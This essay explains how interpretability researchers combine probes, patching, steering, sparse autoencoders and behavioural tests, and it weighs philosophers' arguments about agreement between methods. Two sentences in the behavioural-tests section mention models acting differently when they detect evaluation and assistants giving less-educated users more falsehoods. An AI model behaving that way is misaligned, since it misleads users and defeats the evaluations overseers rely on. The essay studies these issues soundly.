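# Triangulation in interpretability: combining several imperfect tools to support claims about what happens inside a model

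## What each interpretability tool measures and how it can mislead

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how their internal workings produce their behaviour. Developers design the training procedure, but training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, and nobody decides what any one of them stands for. Researchers have built several tools for looking inside a trained network, and each gives wrong answers in some known circumstances. Triangulation means testing one claim about a network with several tools, chosen because they should fail for different reasons, and treating their agreement as support for the claim.

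Most of this work concerns large language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. A model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the lists at other tokens, and adds it to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers that a network computes at some internal point while it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites the running total as one reason these models are suited to analysis, because researchers can split activations into the contributions of separate components. A list of activations is also a point in a space with one dimension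 per number, which is why researchers so often talk about directions.

All the tools can be applied to the same question, whether a model represents that a sentence is false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied this in Meta's LLaMA-2 family of language models, using short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada".

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from activations. To build one for falsehood, a researcher runs many labelled sentences through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and fits a rule that separates the true sentences from the false ones. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler direction, the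 average activation of the true sentences minus that of the false ones, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. With either method, the researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences that weren't used to fit it.

High probe accuracy shows that a simple rule can recover the label from the activations, but the rule may be tracking something that only correlates with the label. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the truth of city sentences without "not" correlates at 0.85 with the log probability the model assigns to them, so a probe that detects unsurprising sentences would look like a truth probe. When "not" is added, the correlation drops to −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier truth probe failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded by training some of their probes on sentences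 together with their negations, so that tracking the association between a city and a country no longer helps. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly prioritized a probe's performance on new kinds of data over its performance on data like its training set.

A probe is a readout method, which reads activations without changing them. Patching, ablation and steering are interventions, which change activations to measure the effect.

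### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another and measures how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark wrote a prompt that labels two example statements as TRUE or FALSE and ends with the Chicago sentence, followed by "This statement is:". A second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the final statement true. They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and stored its activations. Then they ran the Chicago prompt repeatedly, each time overwriting the activation at one layer and one token with its stored counterpart and letting the rest of the computation proceed normally. After each run they recorded the log probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

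If patching an activation shifts the model's output a lot, that activation influences the answer. LLaMA-2-13B had three groups of such activations. One probably encodes which city the sentence is about, and another already encodes the answer word. The third covers the last word of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that it stores whether the statement is true. Patching the first group also shifts the answer, but that is like changing the city's name in the prompt, so the group need not encode anything about truth. Patching therefore shows which activations influence the answer, but researchers still have to work out what those activations encode.

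Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, or by deleting only the part that lies along one direction. If the answers get worse, either the model was relying on what the researcher removed, at least on those prompts, or the deletion pushed the network into a state it never otherwise enters, as any crude edit can. If nothing changes, the model may still use the removed information, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) provides some direct evidence of such copies. It describes training a truthfulness probe, then a second one that had to be perpendicular to the first. The second probe also beat chance, so deleting the first direction would have left another informative direction in place.

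Patching has a subtler failure when researchers swap only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first is +1 on true sentences and −1 on false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but later layers would push the answer towards "TRUE" if it rose. Now patch along the diagonal, $(1, 1)$. The false sentence's activation, $(-1, 0)$, takes on the true sentence's value along that diagonal and becomes $(0, 1)$. The answer moves to "TRUE" and the patch looks like a success, although the unpatched model never uses $a$ or varies $b$. A probe along the diagonal would also separate the sentences perfectly, so both tools would pick out a direction that plays no part in how the model normally gets its answer. Makelov and colleagues identified this problem in 2024. *Sparse Autoencoders for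 Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, works through an explicit example as an illustration and doesn't claim that every trained system behaves this way.

### Steering

Steering adds a direction $v$ to an activation $h$ at a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses, giving $h + \alpha v$, whereas patching inserts values that the model itself produced on another input. The direction often comes from a probe or from a difference of averages. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in this way and got the model to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They also found that difference-of-averages directions influenced the output more than directions from logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure. The two kinds of probe classified about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

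A successful steering experiment shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but it is harder to tell what they are responding to. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) asks a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to factual statements. It adds a candidate truth direction on false statements to see whether "No" turns into "Yes", and removes it on true statements to see whether "Yes" turns into "No". A direction that represented only the word "Yes" would pass both tests. Asking whether the same statement is false could catch this, because it reverses the truthful answer. Other problems are harder to fix. Barez and colleagues note that one added vector can affect several features at once or reach the output through a pathway that has little to do with the concept, and that a direction that works on one set of prompts may do nothing on another.

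### Dictionary features

With probes and steering, the researcher starts from a concept and looks for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, which breaks the network into parts, guesses what each part does, and then tests the guess. The best-known tool for the first step is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Its training penalises both the error in the approximated activation and the total weight on the directions in use.

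The directions, or dictionary features, have no labels at first. Someone collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and a person or, often now, a language model writes a label that fits them. For the running example, a researcher would search the dictionary for a feature labeled something like "false statement" and check whether it is active on the Chicago sentence. If it is, and if the label also fits new text, the activations contain a recurring direction that correlates with falsehood.

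A feature's label is usually what misleads. A feature for passages that debunk myths, or one for the word "incorrectly", could have top examples that look just like those of a feature for falsehood. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* therefore calls for contrasts on held-out text and evidence that the label distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. Researchers can also miss a concept that the model does represent. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, where a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. A valid falsehood feature could then be inactive on the Chicago example because a "wrong country" feature had covered it, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model does not register the error.

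### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. It is easy to run and needs no access to the model's internals. To test whether a model can recognise falsehoods, for example, we can show it a few thousand statements and count how many it correctly judges true or false. Good results show that the model gets this kind of question right on this kind of input.

Behavioural tests show what a model answers, but not how it computes the answer. Two models can give identical answers through different computations. A model that answers "No" when asked whether Chicago is in Canada could be assessing truth in some way, or relying on the fact that "Chicago" and "Canada" seldom occur together in text. Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Marks and Tegmark cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that assistants output more falsehoods when the prompt includes the biography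 of a less-educated user. A tester using such prompts would underestimate what the model's activations contain. Some models can also recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently, which a count of correct answers will not reveal.

### Present, used, mechanism

Much confusion in the field comes from treating three different claims as one. The weakest is that the activations contain information about falsehood. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so changing it would change the output. The strongest specifies the mechanism, which Barez and colleagues define as the organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce a behaviour.

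A probe can detect information that is present in a model but does not drive its output. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones in the language model Minerva-7B with an accuracy of 0.77. Deleting the probe's direction across a band of layers restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it. Deleting a different direction, tied to the false word itself, restored it in 11. Redundant copies of the information elsewhere in the model might partly explain why the first deletion failed. But the 11 successes show that the true answer could be restored on some of these prompts, so the probe had probably found information that was present but not driving the falsehood.

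Sometimes a model does use the information a probe finds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment on an LSTM, an older type of language network, in which researchers trained a probe to read whether a sentence called for a singular or plural verb. On sentences the network got wrong, adjusting the activation pattern the probe had identified improved accuracy, which is evidence that the network used that pattern.

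Evidence that a model uses some information is still not enough to identify a mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position* with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations supports the claim that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations also changes refusals, that supports the claim that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result identifies *the* refusal mechanism or shows that the finding will hold for new attacks. To get stronger evidence of a mechanism, researchers test whether a set of components is necessary (the behaviour fails without it) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when everything else is disabled). Barez and colleagues report that sets small enough to understand rarely pass both tests, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the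 variation in the behaviour.

| Tool | Information is present | Model uses it | This is the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, if the probe is not tracking a correlate | No evidence | No evidence |
| Patching and ablation | Indirect evidence | Yes, on the tested prompts | Partial evidence |
| Steering | Weak evidence | Shows that the direction can affect the output | No evidence alone |
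| Dictionary feature, read only | Yes, if the label holds on new text | No evidence | Suggests candidate parts |
| Behavioural test | Somewhere in the network, barring shortcuts | Indirect evidence | No evidence |

### Triangulation, invariance tests and replication

The word triangulation comes from surveying, where it means using distances that are easy to measure to calculate one that is hard to measure. The clearest definition for research is in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017), which defines it as strengthening a causal conclusion by integrating several approaches, each with "different (and assumed to be largely unrelated) key sources of potential bias". Its minimum criteria include that the approaches address the same underlying question, and that researchers state each approach's main biases and, where they can, the direction in which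 each would push the result. Agreement between approaches is the strongest evidence when their biases would have pushed the results in different directions. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* says that researchers normally choose the approaches in advance so that they complement one another.

Lawlor and colleagues also explain that applying many statistical techniques to one dataset does not count as triangulation. If the dataset omits an important confounder, all the techniques will agree on the same wrong answer. A similar problem can arise in interpretability. Marks and Tegmark compared several ways of fitting a probe and got consistent results. But had they trained every probe only on the plain city sentences, each could have picked up the same association between cities and countries, and their agreement would have been little evidence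 that they had detected truth. A probe and an ablation experiment make a better pair because they can fail for different reasons. The probe can pick up a correlate in the training sentences, while the ablation can miss something the model uses if the model has spare copies of it. Triangulation still requires both methods to address the same question. If the probe succeeds and the ablation has no effect, the results may not conflict, because the probe tests whether information is present and the ablation tests whether the model uses it.

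An invariance test keeps the method and changes the conditions, such as the wording or the language. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for dictionary features involved in translation in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, under four combinations of source, target and prompt language. In Gemma 2, it found between 42 and 83 consistent features per combination, but only 22 appeared in all four. The study then tested whether such features stay causal across those changes. This test filters out findings that depend on one phrasing, but not errors built into the dictionary, which stays the same throughout.

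Replication repeats a study with the same approach, ideally by other people on fresh data. It guards against chance findings and careless mistakes, but it also repeats any bias in the approach. Meta-analysis pools the results of similar studies to get a more precise estimate. *Occupational differences in COVID-19 incidence, severity, and mortality in the United Kingdom* contrasts systematic reviews, which look for similar studies that should yield similar findings, with triangulation, which looks for different kinds of study that might be expected to disagree.

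The epidemiologists' definition of triangulation assumes that the methods' biases are unrelated. That assumption needs checking for probes, patches, steering vectors and dictionaries, which often work on the same activations from the same sentences. When do these tools fail independently, so that an error by one doesn't make an error by another on the same claim more likely? And when they do, can agreement among tools with unknown error rates replace one validated method, whose error rates researchers have measured on cases with known answers?

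## Philosophers' arguments about agreement between methods

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether agreement between methods supports a claim, mostly using examples from physics and biology. They call a result "robust" when several different methods produce it, and they call checking for such agreement "robustness analysis". Much of the debate is about whether a scientist who already has one reliable method gains anything by adding others.

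### The argument from coincidence

Suppose two methods that work on unrelated principles give the same answer. If the answer is right and both methods work, the agreement is unsurprising. If the answer is wrong, both methods made the same error independently, which would be quite a coincidence, so the answer is more likely to be right. The argument is stronger when there are many possible answers, because two methods that each produce a number will rarely match to within a few per cent by luck, while two methods that give only "yes" or "no" will often agree by luck.

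William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, called one version of this idea the "consilience of inductions". He used the term for cases where a theory based on one kind of fact also explains a quite different kind. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, explained both the orbits of the planets and the slow shift in the direction of the Earth's axis. Whewell was concerned with several kinds of evidence for one theory, whereas later philosophers mostly discuss several ways of measuring or observing one thing.

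Philosophers' standard example is the French physicist Jean Perrin, who argued in 1913 that atoms exist. Part of his case was that thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number gave roughly the same value. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, about $6 \times 10^{23}$ in two grams of hydrogen. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, lists some of the phenomena that philosophers cite in this example, including radioactive decay, electrochemistry, the radiation from hot bodies, and Brownian motion (the jiggling of tiny particles suspended in a fluid). If matter weren't made of molecules, there would be no such number, and no obvious reason for calculations based on such different phenomena to agree. The philosopher Wesley Salmon said the agreement would then be "miraculous" (quoted in Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and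 Independent Evidence*).

Ian Hacking applied similar reasoning to microscopes in 1983. He asked when we should believe that a structure seen under a microscope is really in the specimen and not produced by the instrument. One of his answers was that we should be more confident if different kinds of microscope reveal the same structure, because they rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". Light microscopes and electron microscopes both have defects, but there is no reason to expect those defects to produce a spot in exactly the same place.

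In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt turned this habit of scientists into a general procedure. Researchers analyse several independent ways of deriving or measuring something and look for what stays the same across them. They then work out how far the agreement extends and what conditions it depends on, and explain any cases where it breaks down.

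He supports this with a calculation. Suppose an argument has $m$ steps, each with an independent probability $p_0$ of being wrong. The whole argument succeeds with probability $(1-p_0)^m$, so ten steps with a 5 per cent error rate give only about a 60 per cent chance of success. If there are instead $m$ independent arguments for the same conclusion, each sufficient on its own and each with probability $p_0$ of failing, they all fail with probability $p_0^m$. Three arguments that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail only 0.1 per cent of the time. However, the probability that a conclusion they agree on is false also depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand.

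Wimsatt also thinks that if there is only one way to measure a quantity, claims about its value are untestable, since nothing else can contradict them. This is a good reason not to rely on a single unchecked method. It applies less to a method that researchers have already checked against known answers, because those answers were a second way to determine the quantity.

The calculation assumes that the methods fail independently, and Wimsatt gives a detailed example of scientists wrongly believing that they did. The example concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of group selection, almost all of which predicted that it would rarely matter in nature. But in Wade's experiments on flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overcome opposing individual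 selection under a wide range of conditions.

Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption on its own made group selection look weaker. One was equivalent to assuming that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have a much larger effect on selection. The modellers included supporters of group selection as well as sceptics, so partisanship doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

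### Methods should also disagree when the concepts differ

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure what their names suggest. Researchers measure several traits with several methods and record the correlations between all the sets of scores in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A test has what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with scores for the same trait from other methods, and discriminant validity if they correlate only weakly with scores for different traits, even those from the same method.

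For example, an interpretability researcher might study two concepts, "this sentence is false" and "this sentence has unusual wording", with two tools, probes and dictionary features. The researcher fits one probe and picks one dictionary feature for each concept, then uses all four to score the same 500 sentences. The correlations below are invented.

| | Probe: false | Probe: unusual | Feature: false | Feature: unusual |
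|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: false | 0.90 | | | |
| Probe: unusual | 0.25 | 0.88 | | |
| Feature: false | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 | |
| Feature: unusual | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

The numbers on the diagonal compare each set of scores with a repeat of the same measurement, for example from a probe fitted to fresh sentences. The numbers that compare the two tools on the same concept are high (0.70 and 0.65), and all the others, which compare different concepts, are low. So the tools agree about which sentences are false and which have unusual wording, and their scores distinguish the two concepts.

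Now suppose the 0.70 and 0.65 stay the same but all the low numbers rise to about 0.65. The two falsehood measures still correlate at 0.70, but the falsehood probe now correlates almost as strongly with the feature for unusual wording. All four measures are therefore probably tracking the same thing, such as how improbable each sentence is under the model. A researcher who had measured only falsehood would have counted the 0.70 as support. It would also be a bad sign if the two probes correlated with each other at 0.80, as did the two features, but a probe and a feature for the same concept correlated at only 0.30. The scores would then depend more on the tool than on the concept.

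The researcher also has to include plainly worded false sentences and oddly worded true ones in the test. If every false sentence in the set is also oddly worded, the scores will correlate even if both tools are perfect.

The matrix is most useful when nobody has a validated method. Campbell wrote that researchers can test their measures only against other imperfect measures, with "no 'criterion' to check them against". If someone knows which sentences are false, they can score each tool directly. Without that knowledge, the matrix can expose a bad measure, but passing it doesn't prove that the label is right. Both falsehood measures could be tracking a third property that has little to do with wording, such as how controversial a sentence is. According to Wimsatt, Campbell and Fiske found that very few of the concepts social scientists use do well on both kinds of validity.

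### Stegenga on conflicting evidence

Stegenga accepts that agreement between independent methods would be good evidence, but he doubts that scientists often have it. They frequently develop a new technique because they can't study something with the existing ones, so they may have nothing to compare it with. When they do, they may have calibrated the new technique against the old one, as William Bechtel pointed out, and the calibration then partly explains why the two agree. Stegenga adds that several poor experiments with the same result are no better than one, just as several invalid arguments for a conclusion are no better than one.

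Independence is also hard to define. Stegenga and Menon distinguish two senses. Methods are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, as Hacking's microscopes do. They are probabilistically independent, given the hypothesis, if learning one method's result would not help us predict the other's once we knew whether the hypothesis was true. Stegenga and Menon argue against a common assumption among philosophers that ontic independence is enough to make agreement count for more. They describe cases where ontically independent pieces of evidence support a hypothesis less together than one of them does alone.

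Stegenga and Menon say a shared assumption is a problem only when there is a real chance that it is false. If two instruments both rely on wave optics, their agreement is still informative because hardly anyone doubts wave optics.

Stegenga's main objection is that when scientists use several methods, the results usually conflict. They may be inconsistent, as when experiments in petri dishes support a hypothesis and experiments in test tubes contradict it. Or they may be so different in kind that nobody can tell whether they agree. To compare a result in mice with a mathematical model and a survey of patients, researchers need further assumptions, which may be doubtful.

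Stegenga's example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to think that it travels only by contact and over short distances, because outbreaks seldom had the widely dispersed pattern of airborne diseases, and nurses and doctors rarely caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Virologists and occupational health experts were more likely to think it could be airborne. They cited mathematical models and a case where one passenger on a grounded aeroplane infected many others, whose seat positions suggested that the virus had travelled through the air. The many kinds of evidence did not agree, and he says that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases because the variety of evidence caused the problem.

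Stegenga concedes that one example can't establish how often evidence conflicts. He suggests that philosophers might underestimate how often it does because they mostly read histories of scientific successes, and agreement is easier to see in hindsight.

In 2013 Jacob Stegenga adapted Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to the problem of combining evidence from different methods. Each method gives a ranking of the competing hypotheses by how well its evidence supports them, much as a voter ranks candidates. A rule then combines these rankings into one overall ranking, and it should work whatever the individual rankings are. If every method ranks A above B, the rule should too. How it ranks A and B should depend only on how the methods rank those two. It also shouldn't always copy one method regardless of the others. When there are at least three hypotheses, no rule satisfies all of these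 conditions.

Majority voting among methods can fail to produce a consistent ranking of hypotheses. Suppose one method ranks the hypotheses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three methods rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

Always copying one method would satisfy the other conditions, but the theorem applies only when all we have are rankings, so it isn't a general argument for relying on one method. If researchers know how often each method errs, and how often the methods err together, they can work out how strongly each result favours each hypothesis and combine the results using probability theory. The theorem is therefore mostly a problem when the error rates are unknown.

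*Robust and Discordant Evidence* draws on clinical research to argue, against Stegenga, that robustness still has an important role as a goal for scientists. Wimsatt had already argued in 1981 that conflict between methods can be useful. If two instruments disagree about the same object, at least one must be distorting it, and finding out which one teaches us about both the instruments and the object.

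Wimsatt gives an example from astronomy. Combining many images of Mars cancelled out random noise, but it also removed the moon Deimos, because Deimos was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the procedure to recover it. He says what we learn from a mismatch is proportional to what we already know. I think this concedes part of Stegenga's point, since researchers who know little about their methods will learn little from conflicts between them.

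### Hudson's objection and the mesosome

Robert Hudson goes further than Stegenga in *Seeing Things* (2014), arguing that scientists don't really rely on agreement at all. On his account, they establish that one procedure is reliable and then believe its results, and agreement with a less reliable procedure adds little. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2019) illustrate the point in *Vindicating Methodological Triangulation*: someone who has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 learns nothing from a person who says that every sum comes to 4. They also summarise two of Hudson's arguments. He claims that many celebrated successes of triangulation weren't really examples of it, and that probabilistic defences assume that the processes behind the methods are independent, so that only the methods' reliability could explain why they converge.

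On Hudson's view, one validated method is enough, but whether this avoids relying on agreement between methods depends on how scientists came to trust it. If they tested it on cases with known answers, they did not need other methods of unknown quality. If they trusted it because it matched older procedures, they still relied on agreement, only at an earlier stage.

Adding a second method can also be worthwhile when the first is already good. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. A reliable test provides strong evidence only if its assumptions are true, and scientists can be wrong about those. A second test that agrees with the first can be evidence that the first is working properly, or a backup in case it isn't.

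Philosophers have debated these issues using the example of the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. Cell biologists saw it in electron microscope images of *Bacillus* cells in the 1950s and 1960s. Stegenga and Menon recount how Philip Fitz-James, who named it in 1960, preserved the bacteria with several different techniques and saw mesosomes under both electron and light microscopes. He also claimed to have seen them in living bacteria using a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species, and in the 1970s scientists were still trying to work out what they did. Most biologists eventually decided that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because new ways of preserving bacteria cast doubt on the earlier images.

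Nicolas Rasmussen concluded in 1993 that robustness hadn't been much help to biologists. They had used the agreement between their methods to argue for mesosomes, which didn't exist, and had explained away conflicting results as differences in experimental set-up. Sylvia Culp replied in 1994 that robustness had worked. Whether mesosomes appeared depended on how the sample was prepared, so the evidence for them wasn't robust, and that is how scientists found out that they were artefacts. Hudson first argued in 1999 that biologists settled the question by deciding which preparation procedures were reliable and trusting those. Rasmussen answered his critics in 2001.

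Culp and Hudson can both explain how the episode ended, but neither of their rules would obviously have helped a biologist in 1965, who needed some reason to suspect the standard preparation for electron microscopy. Someone who trusted agreement would have found plenty of it, and someone who trusted the most reliable procedure would probably have chosen electron microscopy with that preparation, which produced the artefact.

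### Schupbach on ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier methods left open. We should expect the new method to give the same result as before if the favoured hypothesis is true, and a different result if the rival is true. He thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for independence between methods.

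His main example is the research that led up to Perrin's argument. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen granules from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He first suspected that the motion was peculiar to that plant, so he tried other pollens, and they moved too. To test whether the motion came from something special about living matter, he ground up minerals, and those particles also moved. Later experimenters varied the fluid, the container and the lighting. By the time Einstein explained the motion in 1905 as the effect of molecules in the fluid, these experiments had already ruled out most of the alternative explanations.

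These experiments weren't independent in any strong sense. Most used much the same set-up with one thing changed, so if one was misleading, the others might well have been misleading for the same reason. Schupbach argues that they were still exactly the right experiments, because each change targeted a particular rival explanation.

A made-up calculation shows the difference this makes. After seeing several pollens move, suppose someone gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis $H$ that the motion comes from the fluid, 0.5 to the rival $H'$ that it comes from a vital force in living matter, and 0.1 to a catch-all $C$ for everything else. They now test powdered mineral. $H$ makes it almost certain that the particles will move and $H'$ makes it almost certain that they won't. Writing $E$ for the earlier evidence and $R$ for the new observation of movement, Schupbach's conditions give

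$$P(H \mid E, R) \approx \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(C \mid E)\,P(R \mid C, E)}$$

If $C$ gives the movement a probability of one half, the probability of $H$ rises from 0.4 to $0.4/0.45$, or about 0.89. Testing another pollen instead would have raised it only to about 0.42, because $H$ and $H'$ both predict movement in that case. How much the probability of $H$ rises depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

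This explains what went wrong with the mesosome. Adding light microscopes to electron microscopes ruled out a quirk of electron beams as the source of the structure, but it didn't rule out damage during preparation. The limitation is that someone has to think of the rival explanation. In the calculation above, $C$ had only a small probability. If it had been much larger, eliminating the vital force would have achieved much less. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) also examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreement is between theoretical models rather than experiments.

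On Schupbach's account, a validated method doesn't automatically need a second method alongside it. Its success on known cases already rules out many alternative explanations of its results, such as that it gives the same answer to everything. The main alternative left is that the new case differs from the known ones in a way that makes the method fail. A second method is worth running if it could detect that failure, and otherwise it adds little, however different its principles are.

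### When nobody knows which method is best

Heesen and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a researcher has several methods and doesn't know which to trust. Their example is the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who in the 1890s estimated the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia's Seventh Ward. He had the families' own estimates, the average pay for their occupations, estimates of the working time they had lost, and the appearance of their homes. He had doubts about all four, so he based his estimates on three or more of them.

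Heesen and colleagues treat each method as casting one vote for an answer. The researcher accepts the answer with the most votes and breaks ties at random. Suppose there are four possible income brackets and three methods, each of which picks the right bracket with probability 1/3 and each wrong one with probability 2/9. Voting then picks the right bracket with probability 29/81, or about 36 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for any single method. The probability that voting is right grows with the number of methods and approaches 1.

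They then consider the hardest case for voting, in which one method is always right and the other two are pure guesswork. A researcher who knows which method is the good one should use it alone, since voting would reduce their accuracy from 100 per cent to 9/16. A researcher who doesn't know does better by voting, because picking one method at random gives the right answer only 8/16 of the time. The gain from voting can also be tiny. When the good method is right only a third of the time, voting succeeds in 41 cases out of 144 and picking at random succeeds in 40.

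In *Against methodological gambling*, Borut Trpin objects to choosing at random when the methods' votes tie. Trpin considers one perfect method and two that guess among three possible answers. Voting with random tie-breaking is right 17/27 of the time, and picking a method at random is right 15/27 of the time. Without the tie-breaking, voting is also right 15/27 of the time, so its whole advantage came from lucky guesses. Trpin recommends withholding judgement in a tie. A researcher who does this is right as often as one who picks a method at random, but is wrong in 6 cases out of 27 instead of 12, and reaches no conclusion in the other 6. Which policy is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

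These results are the strongest argument for using several unvalidated methods, but they also show how much is lost without validation. In the example with the perfect method, knowing which method is perfect would help much more than any better way of combining the votes. All of the results assume that the methods' errors are independent of one another. Heesen and colleagues say that two methods that almost always give the same answer should count as one, and they leave open how much correlation between errors would cancel the advantage of voting.

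## How much agreement is worth when errors are shared

If we know how often each tool errs and how often the tools err together, we can easily calculate how much correlated errors reduce the value of agreement. Researchers seldom have these figures for interpretability tools, so the example below uses made-up rates to show how the calculation works.

### Three independent tools and one validated tool

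Suppose a researcher has 1,000 claims of the form "this direction represents falsehood", expects one in five to be true, and runs three tools on every claim. Each tool gives a positive result on 80 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. The tools' errors are independent given whether a claim is true, which is independence in Stegenga and Menon's probabilistic sense.

About 102 of the 200 true claims pass all three tests, since $0.8^3 = 0.512$. About 22 of the 800 false claims also pass, since $0.3^3 = 0.027$. So about 83 per cent of the 124 claims that pass are true.

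Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. The odds of a claim $H$ are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are the three positive results, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1,E_2,E_3)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_1,E_2,E_3 \mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2,E_3 \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results are if the claim is true than if it is false. When the tools err independently given whether the claim is true, it is the product of one ratio per tool. Here each ratio is $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$ and the starting odds are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. The final odds are $0.25 \times 2.67^3 \approx 4.74$, or again a probability of 0.83.

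A validated tool that gives a positive result on 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 18, so one positive result raises the odds to 4.5 and the probability to 0.82. Three mediocre tools that agree are therefore about as convincing as one good tool.

Requiring all three tools to agree misses many more true claims, though. All three are positive on only 102 of the 200 true claims, while the validated tool is positive on 180. Accepting a claim when any two of the three tools are positive lets through about 179 true claims, but also about 173 false ones. The probability that a claim is true after three positive results also depends on the 30 per cent false-positive rate. If each tool's rate were really 50 per cent, that probability would be only 0.51.

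### A flaw that all the tools share

Suppose that for 15 per cent of the false claims, something makes all three tools give a positive result. The researcher might, for example, have tested all of them on the same badly chosen sentences. Each tool's overall false-positive rate is still 30 per cent, so on the other 85 per cent of false claims each tool must err at a rate of $0.15/0.85 \approx 0.176$, independently of the others. The probability of three positive results on a false claim is then

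$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.176^3 \approx 0.155$$

instead of 0.027. The likelihood ratio falls from about 19 to $0.512/0.155 \approx 3.3$, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 0.83 to 0.45. Of the 1,000 claims, 102 true ones still pass all three tests, but now about 124 false ones do too.

Adding more tools with the same flaw can't fix this. However many there are, they will all be positive on at least 15 per cent of false claims and at most 100 per cent of true ones. Their combined likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed $1/0.15 \approx 6.7$, so their agreement can raise the odds from 0.25 to at most 1.67, a probability of 0.625.

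Even that ceiling is out of reach unless the tools almost never miss a true claim. In the example, each tool misses 20 per cent of true claims, so each added tool makes unanimous agreement on a true claim rarer, while the shared flaw produces unanimous agreement as often as before. The probability that the claim is true is 0.40 after one positive result, 0.48 after two, 0.45 after three and 0.40 after four. If the fourth tool had the same error rates but didn't share the flaw, a positive result from it would raise the probability from 0.45 to 0.69.

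The table shows how the result changes with the size of the shared flaw. Each tool's false-positive rate is 30 per cent in every row.

| False claims on which the flaw makes every tool positive | Probability after three positive results | Ceiling for any number of tools with this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | none |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 15% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

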